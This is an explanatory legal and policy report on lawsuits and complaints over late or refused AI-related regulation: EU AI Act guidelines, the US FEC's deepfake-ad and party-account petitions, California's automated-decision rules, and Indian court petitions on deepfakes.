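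The last row is too pessimistic. Guidelines are much easier to adopt than binding criteria because neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto them, and the Commission had a draft ready by May 2026. It would most likely publish the final version while the case was pending, and the court would then close the case without a ruling. The suit would have worked mainly as pressure, as the backup camera suit did. That pressure could still be useful, since a government can formally call on the Commission to act by sending a letter, and the Commission then has two months to explain itself.

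### Can anyone sue over guidelines?

A more basic difficulty is that Sweden sued over criteria that would bind everybody, whereas the AI guidelines are "not strictly binding" (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, *AI Act Update*, 2026). Simon, Ridgway and colleagues still expect the guidelines to influence regulators. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

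A company or campaign group almost certainly could not sue the Commission under Article 265 for failing to issue guidelines. The article excludes recommendations and opinions from private actions. Guidelines are not formally either of these, but they are also not binding, and the Commission would not be addressing them to the applicant.

Governments and institutions have a better argument. The part of Article 265 that applies to them refers to a failure to act and contains no such exclusion. In a 1988 case between the Parliament and the Council, the Court of Justice also said that an institution could use this action to obtain a measure that it could not later ask the court to annul. Its example was the draft EU budget, which is only a preparatory step. Guidelines that a law requires by a fixed date seem at least as suitable. But the EU courts usually describe the action as a way to obtain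 measures with legal effects, and the draft budget has a legal effect because the Parliament cannot adopt a budget without it. The text of Article 265 supports the argument, but no judgment seems to have settled whether governments and institutions can use the action to obtain guidelines.

In February 2026, the Commission could also have made the technical argument that Article 6(5) did not yet bind it, because most of the AI Act, including that provision, only began to apply on August 2, 2026. The argument was respectable, but a court would probably have rejected it because it would have made the February date meaningless. The Commission can no longer make this argument, so a government that called on it to act today would be in a stronger position than one that had done so in February.

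The template for monitoring plans was a better target for a lawsuit. The original Act required the Commission to adopt it by the same day in February in an implementing act, which is binding, so a suit over it would have been much more like Sweden's. But in July lawmakers replaced that duty with one to issue guidance by September 2027, which would have left the applicant with nothing to win. Unlike the US Secretary of Transportation under the backup camera law, the Commission cannot extend its own deadlines. It can propose that lawmakers do so, and they may well change the law before a court rules.

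People who cannot sue can still complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, including delay. The Ombudsman can criticize the Commission and recommend a date for it to act, but cannot force it to comply.

### When a national authority ignores a complaint

Guidelines matter mostly to companies. Someone who thinks an AI system has treated them unlawfully is more likely to turn to a regulator in their own country. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale in that country. Complainants do not have to be victims, so researchers and campaign groups can complain too.

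The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require the authority to reply by any date or to give reasons for doing nothing, and creates no right to go to court if the authority stays silent.

EU data protection law gives complainants much stronger rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can complain to a data protection authority about the use of their personal data. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not inform the person of its progress or outcome within three months, Article 78 lets them sue the authority in a national court. Because the regulation sets the three-month limit, they don't have to argue about whether it is reasonable.

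An authority can satisfy the three-month rule with a progress report and then take years to decide. The complainant can challenge the eventual decision, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that national courts must review such decisions fully. In 2024 it added that an authority that finds a breach need not impose a fine or other measure if the problem has been dealt with. The complainant can therefore insist on a proper investigation and a decision, but not on a particular penalty.

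Many people with a complaint about AI could also use the GDPR. A job applicant rejected by a screening program has almost certainly had personal data processed, so they could complain to both authorities and rely on the data protection complaint if they need to go to court. But a hospital technician who notices that an AI system misreads scans, for example, has no data protection claim of their own, because the data belongs to the patients.

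A complainant without a GDPR claim has to rely on national law. Article 85 of the AI Act leaves other remedies in place, and many countries let people sue an authority that fails to decide an application. In Germany they can generally do so after three months, but only if the law gives them a personal right to a decision. A German court might well hold that the AI authority polices the market for the public and owes an individual complainant nothing. The answer could differ from country to country until the Court of Justice rules on the question.

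Article 265 covers only EU bodies, so it doesn't help against a national authority. The Commission can sue a member state that fails to apply the AI Act, for instance by never setting up an authority, but nobody can make the Commission sue. In 1989 the Court of Justice dismissed an action by a Belgian banana trader who wanted the Commission to take France to court, holding that the Commission was free to decide whether to do so. American courts give agencies similar freedom over enforcement under *Heckler v. Chaney*.

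For some of the most widely used systems, the national authority is no longer the right place to complain. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. These probably include the best-known chatbots. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into one of these systems, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. If an ordinary person complains, the Office "may" use its powers, with no deadline.

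The AI Office is part of the Commission, so someone whose complaint it ignored could in theory sue under Article 265. Companies that complained to the Commission about breaches of competition law have done so successfully, because the competition rules entitle them to a reasoned decision. The AI Act gives complainants no such right. Lawmakers could add one by promising ordinary complainants an answer within four months, as they already have for national authorities.

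## The US Federal Election Commission: AI-made campaign ads and an unanswered petition

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, has received two petitions that show how differently courts treat silence and refusal. The first, from August 2019, asked for rules on how political parties report money in certain accounts. The FEC never answered it, and in January 2026 a judge ruled the delay unlawful. In the second, from 2023, Public Citizen (the group behind the chromium and camera suits) asked for a rule against deceptive campaign ads made with AI. The FEC refused in September 2024, so there was no delay to challenge in court.

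The commission has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Making a rule takes four votes, so members of both parties have to agree. With fewer than four members, the FEC has no quorum and cannot make rules.

### Money in special accounts

In December 2014 Congress let the national parties open separate accounts for conventions, headquarters and legal costs, with much higher donation limits than usual. Campaign Legal Center's *Keeping Tabs on Special-Purpose Party Accounts* calculates that one person could give a single party more than $1.7 million through these accounts in the 2023–24 election cycle. In 2015 the FEC published interim guidance on reporting the money but made no rule.

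The law firm Perkins Coie petitioned the FEC for a full set of rules in January 2016. The FEC asked for public comments nine months later but did not respond further. In August 2019 Campaign Legal Center and OpenSecrets, two groups that push for openness in political funding, made a narrower request for consistent reporting, so that the public could add up what went into and out of each account. The FEC invited comments that month, then lost its quorum until December 2020, except for a few weeks in mid-2020.

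The groups sued in October 2023. A few months later, probably because of the suit, the commissioners voted unanimously to reopen both petitions for comment. They received six comments and again made no decision.

### "Potentially" complex

On January 30, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington ruled for the groups in *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission*. He used the TRAC factors, the usual test for delay. The second factor did not apply because Congress had set no timetable. He based his decision on two others: whether a "rule of reason" governed the time the FEC had taken, and how hurrying would affect its other work.

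On the first, the FEC said the petition was "potentially quite complex" because it would need an entirely new set of regulations. Mehta replied that a potentially complex petition might not be complex, and that writing rules from scratch is not necessarily hard. The FEC had not identified any difficult scientific or technical question that might justify years of work. It also said the broader Perkins Coie petition might be a better starting point, but this hurt the FEC's case because it had left that petition unresolved for three and a half years longer.

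The FEC had a better case on competing work. It had faced a backlog of hundreds of matters when its quorum returned and was short of staff, yet it had completed 23 rulemakings by the time the two sides filed their arguments. Mehta accepted that he could not reorder its priorities. But the FEC had spent 587 staff hours on this petition, almost three times what it usually spends deciding whether to start a rulemaking, and it did not explain what work remained. It also did not argue, as the FDA had in *Barr*, that helping these petitioners would only push others back in the queue.

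This reasoning is slightly awkward, because an agency that had spent no time on the petition could have argued more convincingly that other work came first. But it would have had a weaker case on the first factor, so neglecting the petition would probably not have helped it win.

The remaining factors mattered little. Nobody's health was at risk, but courts in Washington have treated the integrity of elections as an important interest. However, the interim guidance and a new search tool on the FEC's website had reduced the harm from waiting. The groups did not allege bad faith, which their claim did not require.

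The FEC also asked Judge Mehta not to count the time it had lacked a quorum. In *Combined Memorandum* (2024), Campaign Legal Center had argued that a temporary loss of the quorum in 2019 and 2020 could not excuse a delay that continued afterwards. Mehta agreed in substance, noting that the quorum had returned at the end of 2020. The FEC then kept its quorum for more than four years, which was ample time to decide.

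Most plaintiffs with only money or information at stake do badly under TRAC. These plaintiffs won largely because the FEC gave so little explanation for its delay. The agency might have won if it had briefly explained what made the petition difficult and given a realistic date for an answer.

### Why not thirty days?

The groups wanted a final decision within 30 days, including a draft rule if the FEC chose to propose one. The FEC called that "nearly impossible" because its lawyers would have to master the subject, weigh the interests involved and write a detailed explanation, which senior lawyers, a committee and the commissioners would review in turn.

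Mehta thought a rushed timetable would serve the public badly. He told the two sides to agree on a reasonable schedule for a final response and propose it to him by March 2, and he kept the case open to monitor progress. Unlike the Third Circuit in the chromium case, he did not promise to impose his own dates if the talks failed, and he set no deadline for the final response.

The order requires a response, which could be a refusal. Under FEC regulations, a refusal needs only a notice that briefly states the grounds. That is much less work than drafting a rule, so refusing is the easiest way for the commissioners to comply quickly.

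### A regulator with two members

The FEC could do neither after March 2 because it had lost its quorum again on May 1, 2025, nine months before the ruling. President Trump had removed a Democratic commissioner, and two Republicans had resigned. A third Republican left later that year, leaving two Democrats. Mehta's opinion discusses the earlier lapse but not this one. The FEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the second lapse, which the commission's chair called the longest in its history.

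FEC's *Week of March 2* (2026), the agency's digest for the week in which the schedule was due, records no commission meetings and lists developments in two other lawsuits but none in this one. A month later, the agency was telling judges in other cases that it had no authority to defend itself. FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), dated April 6, says that Trump had announced two nominees on February 11 and that both were still awaiting Senate confirmation. The petition therefore remained unanswered more than six and a half years after the groups filed it.

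On December 1 a Senate committee approved the nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them (*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Confirmation would give the commission exactly four members, so a rule would need all four votes, two from each party. The new members would also inherit more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, and a staff that has lost many experienced people.

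A missing quorum is a stronger excuse than a heavy workload, because two commissioners cannot cast the four votes required, however hard they work. Campaign Legal Center has accepted this in practice. In a separate case in 2025, after a judge sent a dismissed complaint back to the FEC, the agency asked to pause the order until it had four members. The group did not object, according to its *Plaintiff's Response to Defendant's Motion for Stay* (2025).

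Lawyers in another dispute, over a complaint that the FEC had not acted on, disagree about how far the lack of a quorum excuses delay. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee, NRSC (2026), argues that an agency without a quorum cannot have delayed unreasonably. Senate Majority PAC (2026), a Democratic group, says the inaction was still unlawful. The NRSC seems right about the months when the FEC could not vote, but those months do not excuse earlier delay. The FEC had already delayed the 2019 petition long enough to lose in court before it lost its quorum.

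But a declaration that the agency was too slow does little while it has too few commissioners to act. A court hearing a delay suit against the FEC cannot make the president nominate commissioners or the Senate confirm them. A president who dislikes a regulator with several members can therefore block an effective order by leaving its seats empty. This is less of a problem for agencies with a single head, because an acting official can usually sign a decision.

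### A rule for deepfakes

Public Citizen filed its first petition on AI in May 2023 because it was worried about deepfakes, realistic video or audio of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Federal law already bars candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as acting for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate. A typical violation might be a forged letter on an opponent's letterhead. Public Citizen wanted a rule clarifying that the ban covers deliberately deceptive AI-made ads. It argued that someone who fakes an opponent's words is, in effect, speaking for the opponent.

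In June 2023 the commissioners split three to three on whether to ask for public comments on Public Citizen's first petition. The Republicans who voted against this doubted that the law let the FEC do what the petition asked. Public Citizen filed a second petition in July that discussed the legal question in more detail, and in August the commissioners agreed unanimously to invite comments. They received more than 2,000, compared with six on party accounts.

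In September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking. It instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law without creating new duties. Under this interpretation, the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used, so it covers AI-made media just as it covers a forged signature.

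The FEC reasoned that the existing ban already applied regardless of the technology used, so AI did not need a special rule, and that it could deal with problems case by case. Sean Cooksey, the commission's Republican chair that year, had also argued publicly that the FEC had no general power to regulate AI in political ads. He wanted it to wait for Congress and to study how campaigns were using the technology before acting.

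These reasons are respectable, since a rule written in 2023 might have defined AI badly and political speech has strong constitutional protection. Public Citizen answered that campaigns needed a clear warning before the election, because voters cannot take back their votes when they learn that a video was fake. The interpretation gave only part of that warning. It confirmed that using AI is no defense to fraud, which few people had disputed, but it did not settle Public Citizen's main question, whether a fake video of an opponent amounts to pretending to act on the opponent's behalf. A campaign could argue that it does not if the ad truthfully names who paid for it.

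An interpretation can do more than this by settling a disputed point without a new rule. The Federal Communications Commission did this in February 2024, when it declared that a 1991 law on "artificial" voices in phone calls covered AI-made ones. Weeks earlier, a fake recording of President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters to stay home.

### Challenging the refusal

| | Party accounts | AI-made ads |
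|---|---|---|
| Petition | August 2019 | May 2023, with a second in July 2023 |
| FEC invites comments | August 2019 | August 2023 |
| FEC's answer | None by early December 2026 | Refusal in September 2024 |
| Claim the petitioner could bring | Unreasonable delay | Inadequate reasons |
| Outcome in court | Order to propose a schedule | Apparently no suit |

Public Citizen does not appear to have gone to court over the refusal. It would have had to show that the FEC's reasons were arbitrary, under the same very deferential review that Coinbase faced. Campaign finance law lets the FEC make rules but does not require it to make one on deepfakes. Courts also give agencies wide freedom to develop the law through individual cases instead of rules.

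Public Citizen would have had a better chance in court if the FEC had refused only because it thought it lacked the power. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that question without deferring to the agency. But the FEC's official reason was that the existing ban already applied to AI, which is a choice about how to regulate and much harder to challenge.

The groups in the party accounts case had standing partly because the FEC's inaction kept information from them, and the FEC did not dispute it. A ban on deceptive ads would not have produced a new set of public records, so the safest plaintiff would have been a candidate who had been targeted by a deepfake and was likely to run again.

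Even if a lawsuit had succeeded, the court would most likely have ordered the FEC only to explain its refusal better, and after April 2025 the FEC would have had too few members to do so. Somebody could still sue over the refusal until 2030, because the general time limit for challenging an agency's decision is six years. A new petition seems more promising. It could cite how campaigns have used AI since 2024, and if the FEC ignored it, the petitioner could eventually sue over the delay.

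The FEC was in a worse legal position over party accounts, where it kept working without reaching a decision, than over AI, where it firmly refused. That difference is defensible, because a refusal gives people reasons they can challenge. But people who wanted protection from deepfakes were no better off than if the FEC had stayed silent, and they had a harder case to win.

### The 2026 midterms

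According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), the FEC had only two members going into the November 2026 midterms, and the election cycle was projected to be the most expensive on record.

Even with a full commission, Public Citizen's proposed rule would have covered only some AI-made ads. It concerned deliberate deception about candidates, so an ad with an unlabeled AI-made image of a sunset would not have violated it. The ban it relied on applies to candidates and their agents, but not to independent groups, which pay for many American political ads. A general duty to label AI-made ads would probably need a new law from Congress.

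The FEC had justified its refusal partly by promising to handle deepfakes case by case, but it had no quorum for the whole general election campaign and so could not bring a case. Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, explains that campaign finance law stays in force without a quorum and that the FEC can enforce it once it has enough members. The Justice Department can still prosecute crimes, but neither prosecution nor later enforcement is much help to a candidate who needs a fake video taken down in the weeks before an election.

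Congress provided a slow way around an inactive FEC. A person who complains to the FEC about a violation can sue the agency if it has not acted within 120 days. If the court finds the inaction unlawful and the FEC does not comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. Campaign Legal Center has used this route against Iowa Values, a group that supported Senator Joni Ernst. The procedure works a little like a hammer provision, because the agency's failure to act gives someone else the power to do so. But a candidate who complained about a deepfake on Labor Day could not sue the FEC for inaction until after Christmas, when the election would be over. The procedure also does not cover petitions for rules.

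## California: late rules on automated decisions

In California, a business group sued over late privacy rules, asking the court to make the agency act faster and to postpone enforcement. The trial judge postponed enforcement but set no deadline for the rules that were still missing. Some of the missing rules were about decisions that companies leave to software, such as whom to hire or lend to, and these came more than three years late.

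### Fifteen areas in twenty months

In November 2020 Californians approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that strengthened the state's 2018 privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to enforce it. The agency had to adopt final rules in 15 new areas by July 1, 2022, and could enforce the new provisions from July 1, 2023, according to the California Court of Appeal's *California Privacy Protection Agency v. The Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024). One area was people's right to learn about automated decisions and opt out of them. The law was "essentially a placeholder" on this subject (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so people gained little until the agency wrote the rules.

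The agency did not exist when voters set the date. In October 2021, less than nine months before the deadline, it told the state's attorney general that it was ready to start making rules. It published its first proposal a week after the deadline. On March 29, 2023, the Office of Administrative Law, which checks California agencies' rules before they take effect, approved rules for 12 of the 15 areas. The agency had not finished the rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments or automated decisions, and it promised not to enforce the law in those areas until it had.

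| Step on automated decisions | Date | Time after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for final rules | July 1, 2022 | – |
| First draft | November 27, 2023 | Almost 17 months |
| Formal comment period opens | November 22, 2024 | Almost 2 years 5 months |
| Board adopts the rules | July 24, 2025 | Just over 3 years |
| State approves them | September 22, 2025 | Almost 3 years 3 months |
| Companies must comply | January 1, 2027 | 4½ years |

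### A year to prepare

The California Chamber of Commerce sued the day after the state approved the first rules. It asked the court to order the agency to adopt the missing rules promptly (CalChamber, 2023). It also asked the court to block enforcement of the measure until 12 months after the full set was complete, arguing that voters had promised companies a year to adjust.

On June 30, 2023, Judge James Arguelles of the Sacramento Superior Court ruled in *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency*. The agency argued that the word "timeline" in the measure was too ambiguous to create a deadline. Arguelles replied that if July 1, 2022, were only a date for starting work, nothing would limit how long the agency could take to finish.

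The judge inferred from the year between the measure's two dates that voters had meant companies to have that time to prepare. He said the agency could not ignore one date while enforcing the other. The Chamber did not have to show that the delay had harmed anyone.

But he thought waiting for the last of the 15 areas would defeat the voters' wish to protect privacy. He therefore paused enforcement of each rule separately, for 12 months. The agency could enforce the March 2023 rules from March 29, 2024, and the older rules under the 2018 law stayed in force until then. He declined to set a date for the three missing areas.

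The Chamber had a fair point that companies needed time to prepare. A company can't redesign its systems around a rule it hasn't seen, and the March rules had left only three months before enforcement. Still, the agency had broken a duty to protect the public, and the judge's remedy postponed that protection. Under his order, each month the agency spent on the automated-decision rules would have given companies another month without enforcement. EU lawmakers made a similar choice in 2026 when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

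### The appeal

The Court of Appeal reversed the order on February 9, 2024. California's version of mandamus, the writ of mandate, requires a clear duty, and the three judges found no wording that obliged the agency to wait a year after adopting a rule before enforcing it. They said the gap between the dates could have other reasons. For example, a new agency might need a year to hire investigators and set up procedures. The official voter guide did not explain the gap.

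The judges also pointed out that the agency's own rules let it consider, when deciding whether to investigate a company, how long a requirement has been in force and whether the company has tried in good faith to comply. This protects companies less than a right to a year's grace would, because it depends on the agency's leniency.

The court was right to separate the two dates. The agency had missed its deadline for adopting rules, and the natural remedy was to enforce that deadline, not move the other date. The judges said a court can use a writ of mandate to hold an agency to a time limit, and they told the trial court to consider whether to order faster work on the missing rules. They also noted that the Chamber had waited nine months after the missed deadline to sue, and by then most of the rules were finished.

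Even so, the Chamber got most of the delay the trial judge had given it. The agency never asked the appeals court to suspend his order while it considered the case, so the order blocked enforcement of the March 2023 rules for just over seven of the intended nine months.

On February 15 the trial court asked both sides for written arguments about the request for faster rules, according to the employment law firm Littler. The Chamber instead asked the California Supreme Court to restore the grace period, and CalChamber (2024) complained that companies might now get a month or less between a new rule and its enforcement. On April 24, 2024, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against the implementation of the California Privacy Rights Act Regulations*, and no order to speed up the rules seems to have followed. The Chamber had little reason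 to press for one, because without a guaranteed year to prepare, faster rules would only have brought its members new duties sooner.

### From helping a decision to replacing it

The agency's board looked at a first draft of rules on automated decisions in December 2023 and concluded it was not ready for formal rulemaking. In March 2024 the agency expected to begin formal rulemaking in July, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Reinstates CPPA Enforcement Authority and Confirms No Delay Necessary*. The board did not vote to begin until November 8.

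The draft it approved then, by four votes to one, covered software that replaced a human decision or substantially helped a person make one. It also gave people a right to opt out of some targeted advertising, even when a company used only data it had collected itself. Commenters objected that the definition of covered software could include almost any technology that computes something, and business groups warned that the cost could drive companies out of the state, according to Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024). National Law Review reported the argument for the rules, which was that their benefits would outweigh the costs in the long run.

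Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, cast the vote against the draft. He thought it went further than the privacy law was meant to go. His view made the companies' argument harder to dismiss as self-interest, though it does not settle what the voters meant. Governor Gavin Newsom also told the agency he was concerned about cost and scope, according to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

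The agency published a narrower text on May 9, 2025. It made no further substantive changes after another round of comments, according to its *Draft California Privacy Protection Agency Final Statement of Reasons* (2025). The board adopted the rules unanimously in July. The final version drops references to artificial intelligence and behavioral advertising from the automated-decision rules. They cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, according to Hooper Lundy's *CPPA Agency Finalizes New CCPA Regulations*.

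A company falls outside the rules if a person is properly involved in the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result.

Suppose a large landlord uses software to score people who apply for apartments. If the landlord automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, the rules apply. The landlord must tell applicants beforehand how the software works and what their rights are. It must also either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Applicants can ask how the software used their information and what result it produced. But if a trained employee reads each score together with the rest of the application and is free to disagree, none of these duties apply. They probably would have applied under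 the 2024 draft if the score was an important factor.

The change must have made the rules much cheaper for companies that already have people reviewing such decisions. Privacy groups had wanted the broader definition, partly because people tend to accept what software recommends. The test partly addresses this concern, since an employee who approves every score without thinking does not count as involved. But a company that believes its review is good enough will not notify applicants, who may then never learn that software scored them and so have no reason to complain.

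The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but only those made by businesses that are above a certain size or have large amounts of personal data. An employer can refuse to let applicants opt out if it uses the software only to assess how well they would do the job and the software does not unlawfully discriminate.

Colorado chose a definition closer to California's earlier draft. Its law on automated decisions, which applies from the same day in January 2027, covers software that only guides or assists a decision, if its output has a real influence on the result. The law would therefore cover the landlord's score even with a careful employee in charge. Colorado's rules also came late, since the law replaces a broader one from 2024 that the state never put into effect.

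### Fifteen months instead of twelve

The state approved California's rules on September 22, 2025, according to the agency's rulemaking page. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies that use software for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the automated-decision requirements, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The agency thus gave these companies more than fifteen months after approval, longer than the twelve months the Chamber had unsuccessfully sought in court.

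Nobody appears to have challenged the automated-decision rules in court in 2026. The agency planned to publish a compliance guide for companies that summer and to start teaching consumers about their new rights in the fall, according to Laird (2026), in *Regulations Update*.

The agency is already proposing some changes. CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists the sections on opting out of automated decisions and getting information about them among those affected. The proposal is mainly about browser signals that tell websites not to sell a person's data. The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, opened the formal comment period on December 4 (CalPrivacy (2026)). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date for the automated-decision rules.

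### What consumers could have won

A consumer group could have sued on July 2, 2022, with a stronger case than most of the American plaintiffs in this history had. Both California courts later found the deadline mandatory without weighing anything like the TRAC factors. California judges also apply looser standing rules than federal judges do, and often let residents enforce a public duty without showing a special injury.

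If its case had moved as fast as the Chamber's, the group would have had a ruling by early October 2022. The time saved would have depended on the schedule the court set. OSHA took two years and eleven months to finish its chromium rule after a court set its timetable. At that speed, the automated-decision rules would have arrived in September 2025, the same month they actually did.

The privacy agency could probably have worked faster than OSHA. It took its first 12 sets of rules from proposal to approval in less than nine months, and the automated-decision package in ten. Most of the delay came earlier, between a request for comments on the three missing areas in February 2023 and the formal proposal in November 2024. A court order requiring a proposal by the end of 2023 might have brought the final rules forward by about a year. But a court might also have refused to set a date, as Arguelles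 did when the Chamber asked for one.

The final definition depends on the part software plays in a decision, not the technique behind it. It covers a chatbot that rejects job applicants by itself, just as it covers an older scoring program. A similar definition written in 2022 would have covered the chatbot too, even though the deadline came five months before the release of ChatGPT. This weakens any argument that AI was changing too quickly for the agency to write good rules on time.

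A lawsuit could have done much less about the rules' content. Proposition 24 required rules on access and opt-outs but did not define automated decision-making technology, so a judge could have ordered the agency to define the term while leaving it to choose between the broad and narrow definitions. To challenge the final rules, a privacy group would have had to show that the narrow definition conflicted with the measure, which would have been difficult because the measure contained no definition.

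An earlier deadline might still have affected the content of the rules indirectly. The agency's drafts were broader in 2023 and 2024, and the later rounds gave companies and the governor more chances to press for changes. If a court had set a deadline in 2024, the board might have adopted rules closer to the broad drafts. It might equally have narrowed them sooner, because the objections about cost and legal authority would have been the same and companies could have sued over them.

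People who want stricter rules may do better with the legislature. In 2026 it passed SB 947, which would stop employers from firing or disciplining workers based solely on an automated system's output. The bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate the output, and the employer would have to tell the worker that it had used the system. Under the privacy agency's rules, by contrast, enough human involvement removes the duty to tell the worker anything.

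## India: court petitions on deepfakes

In December 2023 a lawyer, Chaitanya Rohilla, asked the Delhi High Court to make the Indian government regulate AI and deepfakes. No statute required rules on the subject, and Rohilla did not have to show that a deepfake had harmed him. An American court would almost certainly have dismissed the case. The Delhi judges heard it and pressed the government to form a committee. In February 2026 the government issued rules on AI-made content, although no judge had ordered it to.

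### Suing for the public

Rohilla's case is public interest litigation, in which a person can sue on the public's behalf without having to show a personal injury. India's constitution lets the Supreme Court and the High Courts issue mandamus and other orders to protect fundamental rights. Around 1980 judges began to let anyone acting in good faith sue on behalf of people too poor or powerless to do so themselves, and they sometimes treated a letter as a petition. They later heard cases about dangers to everyone, such as pollution.

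Indian judges have also gone further than American ones in deciding what a rule should contain. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), the Supreme Court wrote its own guidelines on sexual harassment at work, which bound employers until Parliament passed a law in 2013.

Under a continuing mandamus, a court keeps the case open and issues successive orders while officials report back. India's Supreme Court developed the practice in the 1990s in a corruption case, where it feared that investigators would stop work without the judges' supervision. American judges sometimes ask for progress reports too, but usually on one overdue action. An Indian case can run for decades and expand to new subjects.

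Researchers have measured the results of the Supreme Court's orders on Delhi's buses. In July 1998, in a case that the lawyer M. C. Mehta had brought in 1985, the Court ordered the city's whole bus fleet to switch to compressed natural gas by the end of March 2001. The city missed the deadline, and the Court extended it more than once. In April 2002 the Court imposed daily fines on diesel buses, and the last of them left service that December, twenty months late. Using monthly pollution readings from 1990 to 2005, the economists Urvashi Narain and Alan Krupnick (2007) found that converting the buses had reduced particles, carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide in the air. They also found that converting three-wheeled taxis had not helped in the same way and that the growing number of vehicles was undoing some of the gains. The order was unusually easy to supervise, since an inspector can tell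 whether a bus runs on diesel.

### What the Delhi petitioners wanted

Rohilla asked the court to have websites that offer deepfakes identified and blocked, and to set guidelines for AI. Rajat Sharma, the editor-in-chief of India TV, sued in 2024, seeking regulation of deepfakes and a block on public access to the apps and software that make them. Kanchan Nagar, a model, brought a third petition on behalf of artists, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025). She asked for guidelines on the commercial use of deepfakes and an amendment to the law against cheating by impersonation.

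In October 2024 the judges told the government to report on what it was doing about deepfakes and asked whether it planned a high-powered committee, according to The Tribune's *HC tells Centre to file status report on deepfake*. The information technology ministry formed a committee on November 20, the day before the next hearing.

The rest of the ministry's answer had little substance. The Delhi High Court's *Chaitanya Rohilla v. Union of India* (2024) reproduces the ministry's report, which described two research projects on detecting deepfakes. One, on fake speech, had a budget of about 4.8 million rupees (roughly $57,000). The other had produced a program called FakeCheck, which some police agencies were testing. The ministry had also set up an advisory group on AI regulation in September 2023 and a subcommittee that November, which had six weeks to write a first draft of guidelines.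 Both had reported, and a year later the government was still examining the result.

The new committee had nine seats, none of them for platforms or victims. Three went to ministry officials, one to the head of the government's cybercrime center and one to a state-run computing institute. The other four went to an industry-backed data security body, two universities and an unnamed lawyer.

On November 21 the court ordered the government to name the committee's members within a week. It told the committee to consider the petitioners' suggestions and foreign laws such as the EU's, and to hear from platforms, telecom companies, websites that provide deepfakes, and victims of deepfakes. The committee was to report "preferably within three months". This order was much milder than the one on Delhi's buses, because the judges did not require a rule or say what one should contain.

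The committee met in December and January. At the second meeting, Meta warned that sophisticated users could easily remove labels and watermarks. The word "preferably" in the court's order had left the judges little to enforce. In March 2025 the ministry asked for three more months, and the court agreed, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025).

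The committee does not appear to have published a final report, and the court does not appear to have decided the petitions. In September 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that similar cases in other High Courts were on hold and now pending before the Supreme Court (Roy, *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*). It is unclear whether the Delhi petitions are among those cases.

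### The rules of February 2026

The ministry amended its rules for online platforms on February 10, 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They introduced a legal category called "synthetically generated information", according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026). It covers audio, images and video made or altered with AI or other algorithms so that they seem real. It excludes routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. It also excludes plain text, so an AI-written news story needs no label.

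Lawful synthetic content must carry a prominent label and, where possible, permanent metadata or an identifier that helps people trace it. The final rules dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label fill at least 10% of the image.

The time limits are much tighter than before:

| Platform's task | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a government or court order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
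| Act on a complaint about intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve an ordinary complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its safe harbor, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. The government publicized the rules again in August, and *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described them as a proposal, though they had been in force for almost six months.

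### Did the petitions bring about the rules?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The technology minister promises rules on deepfakes |
| December 2023 | Rohilla goes to court |
| March 2024 | The ministry advises platforms to label AI-made content |
| November 2024 | The ministry forms the committee |
| December 2024 | The committee discusses mandatory labels |
| October 2025 | The ministry publishes draft rules |
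| February 2026 | The ministry issues the final rules |

The case very probably led to the committee, because the ministry set it up four weeks after the judges asked about one. There is also some evidence that the committee led to the labelling duty. At its first meeting, it discussed mandatory labels and planned to look for gaps in the existing platform rules, which the ministry later amended.

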